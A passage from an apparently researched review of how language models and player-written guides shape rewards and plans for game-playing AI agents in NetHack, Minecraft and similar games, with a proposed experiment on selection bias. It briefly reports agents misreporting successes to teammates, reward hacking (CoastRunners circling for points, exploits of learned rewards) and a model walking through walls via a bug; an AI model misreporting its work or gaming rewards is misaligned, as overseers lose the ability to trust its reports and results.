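The second row comes from Zheng and colleagues and the others from the original Motif experiments, so small differences between the second row and the rest mean little. The table suggests that for early play, a sentence about kills, gold and stairs can replace most of what a language model knows about NetHack. This makes Motif's success weaker evidence that players' writing has shaped the agent.

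Word matching fails when the goal contains a negation. Zheng's group tested it with two opposite goals. One was to collect gold but not kill monsters, and the other was to kill monsters but not collect gold. The two agents behaved almost identically because the goals contain nearly the same words. Given the same goals, ONI produced one agent that concentrated on gold and another that concentrated on combat.

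Evidence is mixed on whether a larger language model helps. With Motif, agents reached the third level more often and found the Oracle more consistently when the reward came from larger versions of Llama 2, though on the original Oracle task they may just have hallucinated more consistently. When Zheng's group ran Motif again with Llama 3.1, the 8B and 70B models gave similar results on the score and Oracle tasks. The smaller model may already have been good enough to judge messages from the early game. Models from 2026 are far more capable than any of these and may rank the messages differently.

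ONI also suggests that giving rare events the same weight as common ones can damage a reward if it leaves too few examples of the common ones. In its third version, the language model compares pairs of messages, as in Motif. When the group kept only one copy of each message, so that common and rare messages were equally likely to appear in a pair, the agents failed to learn. The blank message, which the agent sees constantly, became just one of about 70,000 messages in the data, and the group suspects that the reward model could no longer estimate its value reliably.

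### Rewards with more context

*MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) trained five skills: exploring a level, descending, ascending, trading with shopkeepers and using altars to identify items. Each skill had its own reward. The researchers chose the skills and wrote a prompt for each. A language model then wrote code that combined the skills to carry out a new task without further training.

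Messages alone no longer gave Llama enough information, so the researchers added the hero's dungeon level, experience and other statistics, along with how these had changed over the last 100 steps. Without the statistics, performance dropped to about 30 percent of its full level, and leaving out only the changes caused a similar drop. The researchers explain that a hungry hero may previously have been full or fainting, and the two cases call for different judgments.

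MaestroMotif used recordings of human games from the public-server collection by Hambro's group, as well as games by Motif agents. The human games covered more situations, and MaestroMotif reports that they were important for full performance. Human play therefore shaped this reward directly, through logs of whole games rather than stories that players chose to tell.

The group tested the agents on reaching three places. The Motif agents trained separately for each destination. The agents in the last column received the game score plus a reward for reaching the destination.

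| Destination | MaestroMotif | Motif | Task reward and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Delphi, the Oracle's level | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |

The choice of destinations was based partly on a fan's illustrated guide to NetHack, which presents them as landmarks that players usually encounter. A hero has to pass through Delphi's level to win but can skip the Gnomish Mines, where Minetown is. Two of the three tests therefore measure whether an agent can do what players customarily do. MineDojo's creative goals similarly came from tutorial titles. The tests are still fair, since every method faced the same destinations, but success in the Mines isn't necessarily progress toward winning.

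*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of getting a reward from a language model. On NetHack, asking the model for preferences worked better than asking it for a number or for reward code. Measuring similarity to a description of the goal did worst across the four domains tested. Word matching did succeed in ONI, which seems to conflict with that last result, but ONI divided the reward by the repeat count. Without this division, word matching never succeeded on any of the three tasks tested.

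The same study tried to replace the count with instructions, showing the language model two sequences of observations and telling it to avoid repetition. This worked about as well as counting, but only when the model judged new play during training and the reward depended on earlier observations. When the preferences were collected before training, performance collapsed, probably because the agent's behavior drifted away from the play the model had judged.

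### Recent work without message rankings

*CODE-SHARP* (2026) comes closer to removing the researchers' wording. A language model invented skills for Craftax-Classic, a two-dimensional survival game, and wrote programs to reward them. The researchers had deleted every mention of the game's 22 official achievements from the model's instructions, but the agent still reached them with an average success rate of 67.2 percent, compared with about 39 percent for two earlier methods. However, the model had access to the game's source code, which defines exactly what the player can do, so it relied less on anything players had written.

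Some recent NetHack projects don't use a language model for the reward. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), for example, trains language agents on changes in the game score. It also reports a separate progress measure, taken from *BALROG* and based on games played by people.

*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) instead rewards agents mainly for revealing new parts of the map. It points out that an agent could raise the score forever without leaving the first level, whereas each map is finite. The researchers added four rewards of their own, for dungeon level, better armor, experience and eating. Designers using this approach can reward upkeep, such as eating, because they think it matters, even if no player has ever mentioned it.

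Adding such a reward doesn't guarantee better play. The researchers' method, which learns behaviors from different combinations of the rewards, did best with all five. A standard agent that received the sum of the rewards did best with only two of them, the ones for exploring the map and for dungeon level.

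## Letting the agent read the guides itself

A designer can now do without a trained reward by giving a capable language model the goal, perhaps with a wiki or the game's source code, and letting it play. What players have written then affects the agent's plans, but the game still determines whether the agent has won.

### Knowing and doing

Two years ago this didn't work in NetHack. In the *BALROG* tests, models received the rules, a list of possible actions and their last 16 observations, and chose one action at a time. GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, although it correctly described such food as very dangerous when asked. The best model, o1-preview, got 1.5 percent of the way through the game on average.

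Limited memory may explain part of this. A corpse in NetHack becomes dangerous to eat some time after the monster dies, and a model given only 16 observations may have no record of how long the corpse has been there. But *BALROG* treats such deaths as part of a general "knowing-doing gap". A better guide would have done little to close that gap, much as the hint booklets in TextQuests did little for the weakest models.

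In January 2026, Kenny was still watching models struggle with NetHack through a handmade harness, the software that connects a model to the game. By September, GPT-6 Astra had built its own harness, with helper programs for tedious tasks and files for its notes. It came close to winning on its first attempt and won on its third, on September 21. Players had already been writing NetHack guides for decades, so the improvement must have come mostly from the model and its software. Now that agents can act on advice, gaps in the advice matter more than they did in 2024.

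### The role and the route

Astra played a dwarven Valkyrie in NetHack 3.6.7 on the public server Hardfought and won after 37,140 turns. According to NetHackWiki's *Valkyrie*, players frequently recommend this combination to beginners, and experts use it for fast wins. A Valkyrie starts with a good sword and shield, and most inhabitants of the Gnomish Mines leave dwarves alone.

Guides don't cover NetHack's thirteen roles equally. NetHackWiki's *Wizard mode ascension*, a tour of the whole game in its debugging mode, is written for a lawful Valkyrie, though readers may choose another role. Luxidream, in *How to win really fast*, gives a route for Valkyries and adds, "Not writing this for every role, sorry." An agent that relied on these pages would learn much less about winning as a Tourist than as a Valkyrie.

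Choosing the easiest and best-documented role is sensible if the goal is to win once, and it probably helps the agent. The choice matters more if the goal is to measure how well the agent plays NetHack in general. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, describe wins by bots and AI, including Astra's, as narrow escapes that involved lucky dungeons and "beginner-friendly" roles. They work for a company whose software searches for a winning path, and they report that it finds one within five minutes in nearly 80 percent of dungeons. That gives them an interest in making other wins look less impressive, but they are right that one win with a Valkyrie is limited evidence of general skill.

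It is less clear where Astra got the idea. Kenny describes the game as open book, "including the source". The source code defines what a Valkyrie starts with, and NetHackWiki cites the code for those details. Astra's choice agrees with the wiki's advice, but Astra could have learned that the role is strong from the code, from a guide or from its training data.

The same goes for much of the route, since every winner has to fetch the Amulet and carry it out. The optional stops would be more informative. Wiki advice for a lawful Valkyrie includes collecting armor in the Gnomish Mines, getting a lucky stone at the bottom, and dipping a long sword into a fountain to get the magic sword Excalibur. Kenny published the server's summary of the winning game and material from all three attempts, so someone could check how many of these stops Astra made. Even if it made all of them, that wouldn't show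 whether it had read the advice or worked out for itself that the stops were worthwhile.

Source code contains every rule, including those no player thought worth mentioning, so in that respect it avoids reporting bias. But it doesn't show which rules matter. A guide's author has already picked those out, and for an agent with limited time, that selection can be the most useful part of the guide.

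### Advice for the wrong version

The case for the Valkyrie depends on the version of the game. NetHackWiki lists changes planned for version 3.7.0, in which Valkyries start with a spear instead of a long sword. The chance of getting Excalibur from a dip also falls from 1 in 6 to 1 in 30 for every role except the Knight. Over ten dips, the chance falls from 84 percent (1 − (5/6)¹⁰) to 29 percent (1 − (29/30)¹⁰). Dipping can also attract poisonous snakes and water demons, so an agent that needs more dips faces more danger.

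In NetHackWiki's *Role Difficulty in 3.7.0*, a player asks whether the dwarven Valkyrie is still the strongest choice, especially for beginners. The 3.7.0 changes appear to have become part of NetHack 5.0.0, which was out by May 4 (tux3, 2026). Astra's game used the older rules, so the older advice still applied. An agent given the same advice in the new version would immediately see that its hero was holding a spear, but it might need many dips to notice that Excalibur had become rarer.

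The clearest known case of remembered advice misleading a model is in Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, which describes the model playing the original Pokémon Blue. In that game, guards block the roads into one city until the player brings them a drink from a vending machine. In the 2004 remakes, they want tea instead. Gemini spent many hours looking for tea, which doesn't exist in Pokémon Blue.

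The players who wrote about tea were right about the remakes, so the mistake came from confusing two games, not from what players choose to report. A guide to the correct version would probably have helped. For a second run, the developer told the model to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game, which seems to have prevented some of these mistakes. The drawback is that the model is also supposed to disregard correct advice.

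The case also shows that an agent doesn't always abandon a failing plan. Gemini had plenty of evidence that it couldn't find tea, but it treated this as a reason to keep looking. It kept written goals and summaries, and once a false belief entered them, it read that belief again at every later step, a problem Google's report calls "context poisoning".

### Why a bad plan is easier to correct than a bad reward

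Suppose the customary route through an invented game wins 20 percent of the time, and a less popular route wins 40 percent. An agent reads a guide that praises the customary route, and gives this praise as much weight as 8 wins in 10 games. After n more games on that route, of which it wins s, its estimate of the chance of winning is

(8 + s) / (10 + n)

The estimate starts at 80 percent. It falls to 40 percent (12/30) after 20 games with 4 wins, and to 32 percent (16/50) after 40 games with 8 wins. If the agent has an accurate estimate of the other route's win rate, it will switch.

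Suppose instead that a designer reads the same guide and trains an agent with a reward of 10 for winning and 3 for following the customary route. That route is worth 0.2 × 10 + 3 = 5 on average, and the better one is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4. As the agent practices, it estimates these values more accurately and becomes more likely to choose the worse route. Experience corrects the first agent's mistake but reinforces this one, because it is part of the agent's goal.

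The first agent still has to notice the failure and survive it, or at least keep what it learned. If it has to die once to learn about each of 50 dangers, it respawns 50 times in Minecraft but loses 50 whole games in NetHack. Warnings in a guide are therefore much more useful in NetHack. NetHackWiki's guide to the Valkyrie role warns about fire traps and lava in one late part of the game, and advises retreating from groups of monsters such as soldier ants, even though Valkyries are strong in combat. Advice on when to run from a fight might not have its own wiki page, but the role guide includes it.

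Deaths left out of victory stories can thus reappear as warnings. Players also report them for fun. In the comment on the new release, tux3 describes a starving Valkyrie who had been robbed by two nymphs and then attacked a floating eye, a monster that paralyzes anyone who hits it. A reader can learn from that death without repeating it, but an agent that learns from a collection of winning games gets no such warning.

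A plan that works well enough may never be corrected, because an agent that wins by the customary route has little reason to look for a better one, and anyone who counts only wins won't notice. If a developer later trains the model on its own successful games, the customs in the plan can become habits, and the difference from a skewed reward shrinks.

### Four agents and a dragon

The Minecraft run by Faldor and colleagues shows how much an agent can correct through play. In 2022, Fan's group called defeating the Ender Dragon after starting empty-handed a moonshot. Four years later, the Gemini agents did it in 27 hours and 14 minutes. Their instructions gave the objective in a single paragraph, with no strategy or route. The agents wrote programs to control their characters and received text about their surroundings instead of pictures.

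The agents could search the web, but there is no sign that they did. None of their programs made a network request or referred to a web source, and the agents didn't mention one in chat. Their search tool was separate from these programs, so this doesn't rule out a search. Even if they never searched, the model had learned a great deal about Minecraft in training, so the run was closer to playing from memory than to playing without guides.

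Faldor and colleagues divide the run into thirteen steps, each depending on earlier ones. The table shows the main stages in the order guides usually present them, with the time the team completed each.

| Stage | Time into the run | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Make iron tools and find diamonds | Within about 2 h | Diamonds are optional |
| Light a portal to the Nether | 1 h 42 min | How to get the obsidian |
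| Collect 15 ender pearls | About 5 h 30 min | Where to get them |
| Locate the stronghold | 10 h 46 min | How to search |
| Open the portal to the End | 13 h 17 min | Very little |
| Destroy the last healing crystal | About 26 h 35 min | Fast players can kill the dragon without destroying them all |
| Kill the dragon | 27 h 14 min | Which weapon to use |

The agents followed the usual order, but this is weak evidence that they were copying guides, because the rules force most of that order. Some of their optional choices do resemble players' habits. They hunted Endermen from shelters too low for these tall creatures to enter. They also jumped into the void to get home quickly, and Faldor and colleagues note that human players use this shortcut too. The agents may have remembered these tricks or worked them out themselves.

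The fight took up half the run, and the dragon killed the agents 69 times. About 21 hours in, one agent pointed out that the crystals were restoring the dragon's health, and found that the team could reach them by stacking dirt beside the pillars. The crystals' healing effect is one of the best-known facts about this fight, so the delay probably didn't happen because players had failed to write it down. Either the agents didn't recall the fact when they needed it, or they knew it but had no plan for reaching the crystals. This looks like a smaller version of the gap that GPT-4o showed with rotten food, and reading an ordinary guide to the fight might have saved the team several hours.

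In other cases, the agents learned from playing what they could not have learned from guides. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a quirk of crafting in Mineflayer, the software library that controlled their characters. Ordinary players have no reason to write about it, because they don't craft through Mineflayer. All four agents used the fix, which appeared in 655 of their programs. The agents also kept notes on how to respond to the dragon's behavior, such as by approaching only when it perches, and revised their tactics between attempts.

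The agents' own reports were not always reliable. One agent's program reported a success that hadn't happened, and the agent retracted it two minutes later. Another agent burned to death and one second later reported returning with twelve blaze powder. A teammate noticed the contradiction within three minutes. Both errors made the run sound more successful than it was. An agent that plans from its teammates' messages needs to check them, just as it would check a player's account.

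Routine upkeep continued even though nobody rewarded it. One agent looked for food and beds in the first hour and gathered bread for the team. But the run is a lenient test, since hunger can't kill a player on Easy difficulty. Monsters also do less damage on Easy, yet the team still died about once every 2.7 minutes. It could learn this way only because Minecraft lets players come back after dying.

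An agent without a trained reward can apparently do too much upkeep as well as too little. In a separate 141-hour Minecraft test, GPT-6 Astra retreated into farming after a creeper, an exploding monster, blew it up, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*. It still got further than any other AI system in that test.

Designers can also put players' knowledge into an agent's tools. Faldor and colleagues mention a project from September 2026 in which a single Claude Opus 5 agent used 37 high-level Minecraft tools to kill the dragon on Normal difficulty. Designers choose which activities get a tool, and that choice can make the usual route easier than the alternatives even if the agent never reads a guide.

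### Games without a record

Players have documented NetHack and Minecraft so heavily that an agent's success in them is weak evidence of how it would do in a game that nobody has described. Withholding the guides doesn't solve this problem. Notebookcheck reports that GPT-6 Astra completed the puzzle game Portal without a walkthrough, but players have been publishing solutions since 2007, and the model has probably learned some of them.

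Giving the agent the game's data has the same problem. *GPT-6 Astra盲打魔兽世界，40分钟刷穿新手村* (克雷西, 2026) describes how Astra completed the orcs' starting area in World of Warcraft in 40 minutes without dying or seeing a picture of the game. Astra read the game's database instead of players' guide pages. Before entering the last cave, it learned new skills from a trainer and accepted both of the cave's quests, so it needed only one trip. The article attributes this to reasoning from the quest data and character positions, but millions of people have played this area since 2004, and many have written about it.

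Astra also walked through walls where the navigation data wrongly marked the way as open. The developer considers this exploiting a bug. A guide would be less likely to include such a route, because its author describes how people normally play. Replacing guides with raw data therefore removes some conventions of normal play that the designer may have wanted to keep.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent on this test of new game environments with the standard harness, and 99.9 percent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. It did this by writing down the rules it discovered in a compact logical form. Today's best models don't need a gameplay record to learn a new game's rules, at least when the game is small enough for people to work out during a test.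 NetHack has far more rules, and a mistake can end the game before the agent has learned much.

Learning entirely from play can also lead to strategies that human players haven't recorded. In *Amber Eye*, a hobbyist called 8e9f trained a program to play the card game Slay the Spire from almost no knowledge of its rules. The program won 90 of 100 games on a hard setting and played unlike any player the hobbyist had watched. Its training took about 13.8 million games on a fast simulator, whereas Astra won NetHack on its third attempt. The two games are too different for a direct comparison, but much of the gap in attempts probably comes from what Astra could read or remember before it started.

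## Measuring and correcting the effect of selection

Players still choose much of the footage that agents learn from. General Intuition gets its data from Medal, a platform on track to receive three billion clips a year, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026). Latent Space's *World Models & General Intuition*, an interview with the company's chief executive, describes these clips as highlights and covers a planned move from imitation to reinforcement learning.

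To show that players' choices distort a reward, a researcher would have to change those choices, keep everything else the same, and see whether the reward changes. No published study appears to have done this for a game reward.

### Studies that come close

Jiang and colleagues trained the same reward model on differently filtered sets of clips, then trained agents with each version. Halfway through training, agents sheared sheep in 21.7 percent of episodes when the reward model was trained on 640,000 random clips from MineDojo's database, compared with 47.5 percent when it was trained on the fully cleaned clips. The choice of clips therefore affects how fast agents learn. But the filters removed mismatched speech and small targets, and every clip came from a video that a player had decided to publish, so the comparison does not measure the effect of that decision.

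Baker and colleagues used both web videos and footage they commissioned from contractors, but the two showed different activities, and their agent imitated players instead of learning a reward. As the agent trained on web videos, its errors on other web videos kept falling, but its errors on the contractors' play began to rise after seven passes through the data. They suggest that the contractors may have played differently or that their recordings may have looked different. A test of the effect of selection has to separate these two explanations.

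Kamath and colleagues compared two training sets of equal size, using a model that answers questions about photographs rather than an agent. They trained the model further on about 26,000 examples, of which 6.9 percent involved counting in the first set and 39 percent in the second. The model then answered 50.7 percent of counting questions correctly with the first set and 54.4 percent with the second. This effect is small, about 19 of the 507 test questions.

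In *CausalGame* (2026), language models had to survive in test games by reasoning from skewed evidence. Replacing that evidence with a balanced sample raised the survival rate of models working as agents from 63.8 to 72.5 percent. This shows that selection can mislead a model that reads a record, but the study didn't train a reward on the evidence.

### A test with the players' own choices

Researchers could hire people to play Minecraft normally for many hours with their microphones on, and record everything, including the game's log of meals and deaths. Each player would then mark the clips they would post. The researchers would train the same reward model on three sets of equal size:

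- clips that the players marked,
- clips drawn at random from the same sessions,
- clips from published YouTube videos.

The marked and random clips have the same players, graphics and game version, so they differ only in what the players chose. The YouTube clips show whether real publishing has a similar effect.

MineCLIP trains on video paired with text, and many random clips would have no speech. The researchers should therefore run the test twice. In one run, annotators describe every clip according to the same instructions, so only the selection of footage can affect the result. In the other, the model trains on the players' commentary, and the random clips come only from moments with speech. The difference between the runs shows what the commentary adds.

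The BEDD recordings could be cut into about 81,000 16-second clips, but they have no commentary. New recordings would be expensive. If players mark 26 of every 1,000 moments, as in the audit's invented example, collecting 26,000 marked clips would take a million moments, or about 4,400 hours of play. At the 20 dollars an hour that BEDD's contractors earned, wages alone would be about 89,000 dollars.

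Once the models are trained, the researchers score matched pairs of clips that none of them has seen. One clip in each pair shows upkeep and the other a feat, with similar lighting, length and camera movement. Each gets its own prompt, such as "eat bread" or "dig up a diamond", and the same rival prompts. If F is the average reward for feats and U the average for upkeep, the effect of selection is

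(F − U with marked clips) − (F − U with random clips)

Suppose the marked clips produce rewards of 0.50 for feats and 0.20 for upkeep, and the random clips produce 0.45 and 0.35. The gaps are 0.30 and 0.10, so selection accounts for 0.20 of the first gap. If diamonds are easier to recognize than bread, both gaps include that advantage, and subtracting one from the other removes it.

A second group of pairs would compare standard and unusual routes to the same result under the same prompt. For example, one player gets ender pearls by hunting Endermen and another by trading. If a reward scores hunting higher only when it is trained on marked clips, the difference comes from a custom reflected in those clips.

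Annotators should also measure noise by counting how often captions fail to match the picture in a sample from each set. If one set has a higher mismatch rate, the researchers can shuffle some captions in the other until the rates are equal.

### From scores to behavior

The researchers then train agents on each reward, with the same prompts and the same reward for success, in a task long enough for hunger and retreat to matter. They use the game's log to measure how much time each agent spends eating, gathering food, fighting and mining.

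Agents trained on the same reward can differ a lot. In the cow-hunting experiment by Jiang's group, the official MineCLIP had a standard error of 11.1 points over four runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 22 points. With that much variation, it would take about 20 training runs for each reward to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20-point difference.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) points out that an agent can do badly because the reward model fits its data poorly or because the agent fails to maximize the reward. The researchers should therefore check how much learned reward each agent collects, since an agent that collects little can't show what the reward encourages. In three of the Atari games, agents also did much worse with a finished reward model than with one that kept learning during their training. An agent in the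 proposed test might likewise exploit an error that has nothing to do with players' choices, so someone still has to watch the episodes.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Marked and YouTube clips both widen the gap compared with random clips | Players' choices shape the reward |
| Only YouTube clips widen it | Other differences, such as graphics or editing, are more likely causes |
| All three sets produce the same gap | The model has the same difficulty with any record |
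| The gaps differ but the agents behave alike | Selection affects the score but not behavior in this task |

The second and third results would count against the hypothesis if there were enough runs and clips to detect a difference large enough to matter. The last would count against the claim that selection harms agents.

The direction of the difference also matters, because under an ideal contrastive score, filming more diamond finds lowers the reward for finding a diamond. If feats earn less with the marked clips, selection is lowering the reward for spectacle, not raising it as expected. If they earn more, the model may have seen too few upkeep clips to learn from. Repeating the test with twice as many clips would help check this, because a gap caused by scarcity should shrink.

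### Giving neglected clips more weight

If a designer knows the chance pᵢ that a moment of kind i enters the record, each clip of that kind can have the weight

wᵢ = 1/pᵢ

The invented record held 9 clips of upkeep, 9 of fights and 8 of diamond finds, with chances of 1, 10 and 80 percent. The weights are therefore 100, 10 and 1.25, and they restore the original 900, 90 and 10 moments. The cost is that a few clips now dominate. The effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted clips that would give about as precise an average, is

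n = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the 26 clips, this is

1,000² / (9 × 100² + 9 × 10² + 8 × 1.25²) ≈ 11

If one of the nine upkeep clips shows a player eating rotten flesh, the model will treat it as a hundred such meals. If only one upkeep clip had survived and was weighted to represent all 900 moments, the effective sample size would be 1.2. Weighting can't correct for a kind of moment that was never recorded, because there is no clip to weight.

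The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a similar remedy for a training method that relabels failed attempts as successes at some other goal. Reweighting gave the agent a balanced mix of successes and failures and improved its performance.

The simplest way to reweight data for a contrastive model is to sample clips for training batches in proportion to their weights, so that the mismatched examples change too. But weights based only on the footage can't correct for players who film their meals without talking about them. That correction requires weights that also depend on the words, and even those can't recover clips of eating without commentary, which had no chance of entering MineCLIP's training set. Reweighting is more useful for imitation, which depends directly on how often each action appears in the data.

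An agent's own play can supply some of what recordings leave out. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) describes a toy problem in which the recorded player never made a mistake. A learner that took these recordings at face value struggled to learn how the environment works, because every action it saw earned a reward. A method that combined the recordings with the learner's own trials soon corrected this, and learned faster than a method that used only trials. However, trials only show how the game responds, so a reward model can't learn what people want from them.

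### Recording and rewarding what players leave out

A designer can also pay people to record the neglected behavior, but has to ask for it specifically. Kamath's group had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Under a standard dataset's instructions, 2 percent of the captions described what happened before or after the scene. When the instructions asked for this, 44 percent did. Two other sets of instructions asked for counts and positions. They produced more of both, but only 0 and 1 percent of the captions described what happened before or after the scene. Requiring longer captions didn't solve the problem either.

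For Minecraft, an instruction such as "say why you are eating, and what you are preparing for" would probably work better than "describe what you are doing". Paying players 20 dollars an hour to record as many hours as MineCLIP's training clips cover would cost about 56,000 dollars. The designer must also know what is missing, and the instruction may make players eat more often.

Writing prompts for upkeep and safety takes much less work. A designer can add "eat when hungry" or "retreat from a creeper" to the prompts that earn reward. But a model given 16 frames can't detect whether the agent needed to eat, and the agent may learn to hold bread in front of the camera. The designer can limit this by giving the reward only when the game's hunger value is low.

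A prompt about avoiding damage can reward an agent for doing nothing. Milani and colleagues expected an agent that acts at random to score badly on every question put to human judges except which agent caused the least harm. Such a prompt therefore has to be combined with a reward for getting something done.

Mixing in the game's own reward gives the agent a reason to eat even if no prompt mentions food, as long as starving makes it fail the task. But the game's reward can also introduce exploits, as with the hallucinated Oracle in NetHack. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) cites an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that kept circling to collect bonus points and never finished the race. Dharna and colleagues note that in Minecraft, the VPT agent that earned rewards for items it hadn't made also became worse at learning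 to make better ones. A designer who adds the game's reward therefore has to check the combined reward again.

### Comparing whole episodes

The BASALT contests used human judges instead of a programmed reward. Shah and colleagues chose four Minecraft tasks that are hard to define in code, and BEDD's contractors later recorded the same tasks. A judge read the task description, watched two agents attempt the task in the same world, and chose the better attempt. TrueSkill, a rating system for games, used these choices to estimate each agent's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate.

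A judge who sees the whole episode can notice that an agent damaged a village while building a good house. Judges can also separate qualities that a single score would combine. In the 2022 contest, the winning program created waterfalls about as often as people did, but Milani's group found that it was much worse at choosing a location and taking the picture.

Ranking agents by human comparison takes a lot of labor. *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the organizers needed thousands of comparisons for a reasonably stable ranking. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) reports that the next year they removed 417 low-quality answers, about 12 percent of the total, and kept 3,049 from 65 workers. The remaining answers took 273 hours, or more than five minutes each, and each included responses to several detailed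 questions about the pair.

BASALT used the comparisons to rank finished agents. A designer could also use them to train a reward model, with the same formula that Motif applies to pairs of messages but with each episode's total reward in place of a message's value. Each comparison identifies the better episode but not the moment that made it better, so the model has to infer, for example, that an early meal helped. In 2021 the organizers allowed ten hours of human feedback when they retrained a contestant's agent, which is enough for about 110 comparisons at the pace of the 2022 judges.

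People's judgments can also be biased. Shah's group admitted that judges might give too much weight to unimportant features, but didn't consider this a major problem for the contest, since contestants were supposed to satisfy the judges. It is a bigger problem for a designer who wants competent play, because judges who enjoy daring fights may bring back the preference for spectacle that the designer was trying to remove.

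### Describing rewards in words

In an alternative from 2026, experts name the behavior they want and a vision-language model finds it in recordings. Schmid and Frosio's Trackmania experiment used recordings of only about 21 minutes of driving. Qwen-3.5 estimated road position, forward movement and barrier hits, and the researchers summed each estimate separately over the next 1.5 seconds. They then trained an agent to choose keys that would produce a requested total.

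The agent responded only slightly to the requests. It spent 43 percent of its time in the middle of the road when asked to stay there and 37 percent when asked to avoid it. An agent that imitated the recordings without rewards spent 45 percent of its time in the middle and hit barriers least often. Schmid and Frosio think that small driving errors took the agent into situations missing from its training data, where it stopped following the request.

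The labels don't make rare events such as barrier hits more common, and the researchers conclude that a denser reward requires a different question as well as a model to answer it. For example, a designer could ask how close the car is to the barrier, which has an answer in every frame.

Schmid and Frosio (2026), in *VLMs for Videogame Data Annotation*, measured the quality of such labels on 5,500 frames that a person had labeled in less than an hour. They also used half of these frames to learn a correction that combines the model's answers to all three questions:

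corrected answer = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + b

Here a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the answers, and the weights w and the constant b are fitted separately for each question. A car in the middle of the road is unlikely to be touching a barrier, so the first answer helps correct the third. The table shows F1 scores for barrier hits.

| Model | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.4 | 70.4 | 76.2 |
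| Qwen-3.5 | 39.3 | 51.9 |
| Nemotron2-12B | 21.3 | 55.6 |

A method that combined the models' answers without human labels scored 0.0 on barrier hits, so the hour of human work was worthwhile. But the frames all came from one simple game. In Wreckfest, a demolition game with more complicated images, Nemotron mistook an old damage warning for a new collision.

Labeling also takes a lot of compute. Qwen processed roughly 79 million tokens per hour of play to answer three questions about every group of five frames. Asking all the questions together uses fewer tokens but makes the answers less accurate. ChatGPT-5.4 gave the best labels overall, but its terms of service forbid using them to train other AI.

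Asking a model questions about the recordings removes the selection of words but not the selection of footage. If the recordings never show a player packing food, the model has no examples of it to label, and an agent trained only on those recordings can't learn what packing food leads to.

### Frequency and value

One objection to all these corrections is that players choose what to show based on what they value. For example, they publish the castle they are proud of and cut the hour of digging because it was dull. A reward that covered all play equally would then produce an agent that spends much of its time digging.

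This is a good argument against giving reward in proportion to how often things happen. The weights of 100, 10 and 1.25 restore upkeep to its true share of 90 percent of moments, but that doesn't mean upkeep deserves 90 percent of the reward. The weights should be used to help a model learn what meals look like or what hungry players do, not to decide how much a meal is worth.

*Removing Skill Bias from Gaming Statistics* (2018) warns that a move's win rate in recorded games isn't its real value. Suppose a move has no effect on who wins, and strong players win 60 percent of their games and weak players 40 percent, with or without it. If strong players make the move in 90 percent of their games and weak players in 10 percent, and the two groups play equally often, players win 58 percent of the games in which they make the move and 42 percent of the games in which they don't.

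The actions that win a game are also not always ones that people approve of. In expert walkthroughs of Infocom text adventures, *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) judged 17.2 percent of the actions that earned points to be immoral. A reward based on those walkthroughs would encourage such actions, even though the experts may have taken them only for the points.

In a game with a clear goal, a designer can estimate value directly by continuing many times from the same saved position:

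value of an action = success rate after taking it − success rate after skipping it

If an agent survives a long trip in 80 of 100 attempts with food in its pack and in 55 of 100 without it, the estimated value of packing food is 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.06. If food makes no difference to survival on a short trip, the value of packing it there is zero. A reward based on these values would favor preparation when it matters without making the agent eat constantly. Estimating the value of a single decision this way takes 200 attempts.

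This method doesn't work for the task "build a haunted house", which has no success rate to measure. The videos that players chose to publish may be the best available evidence of what people want, and correcting for selection would discard that evidence. The videos are better evidence about the finished house than about how to stay alive while building it.
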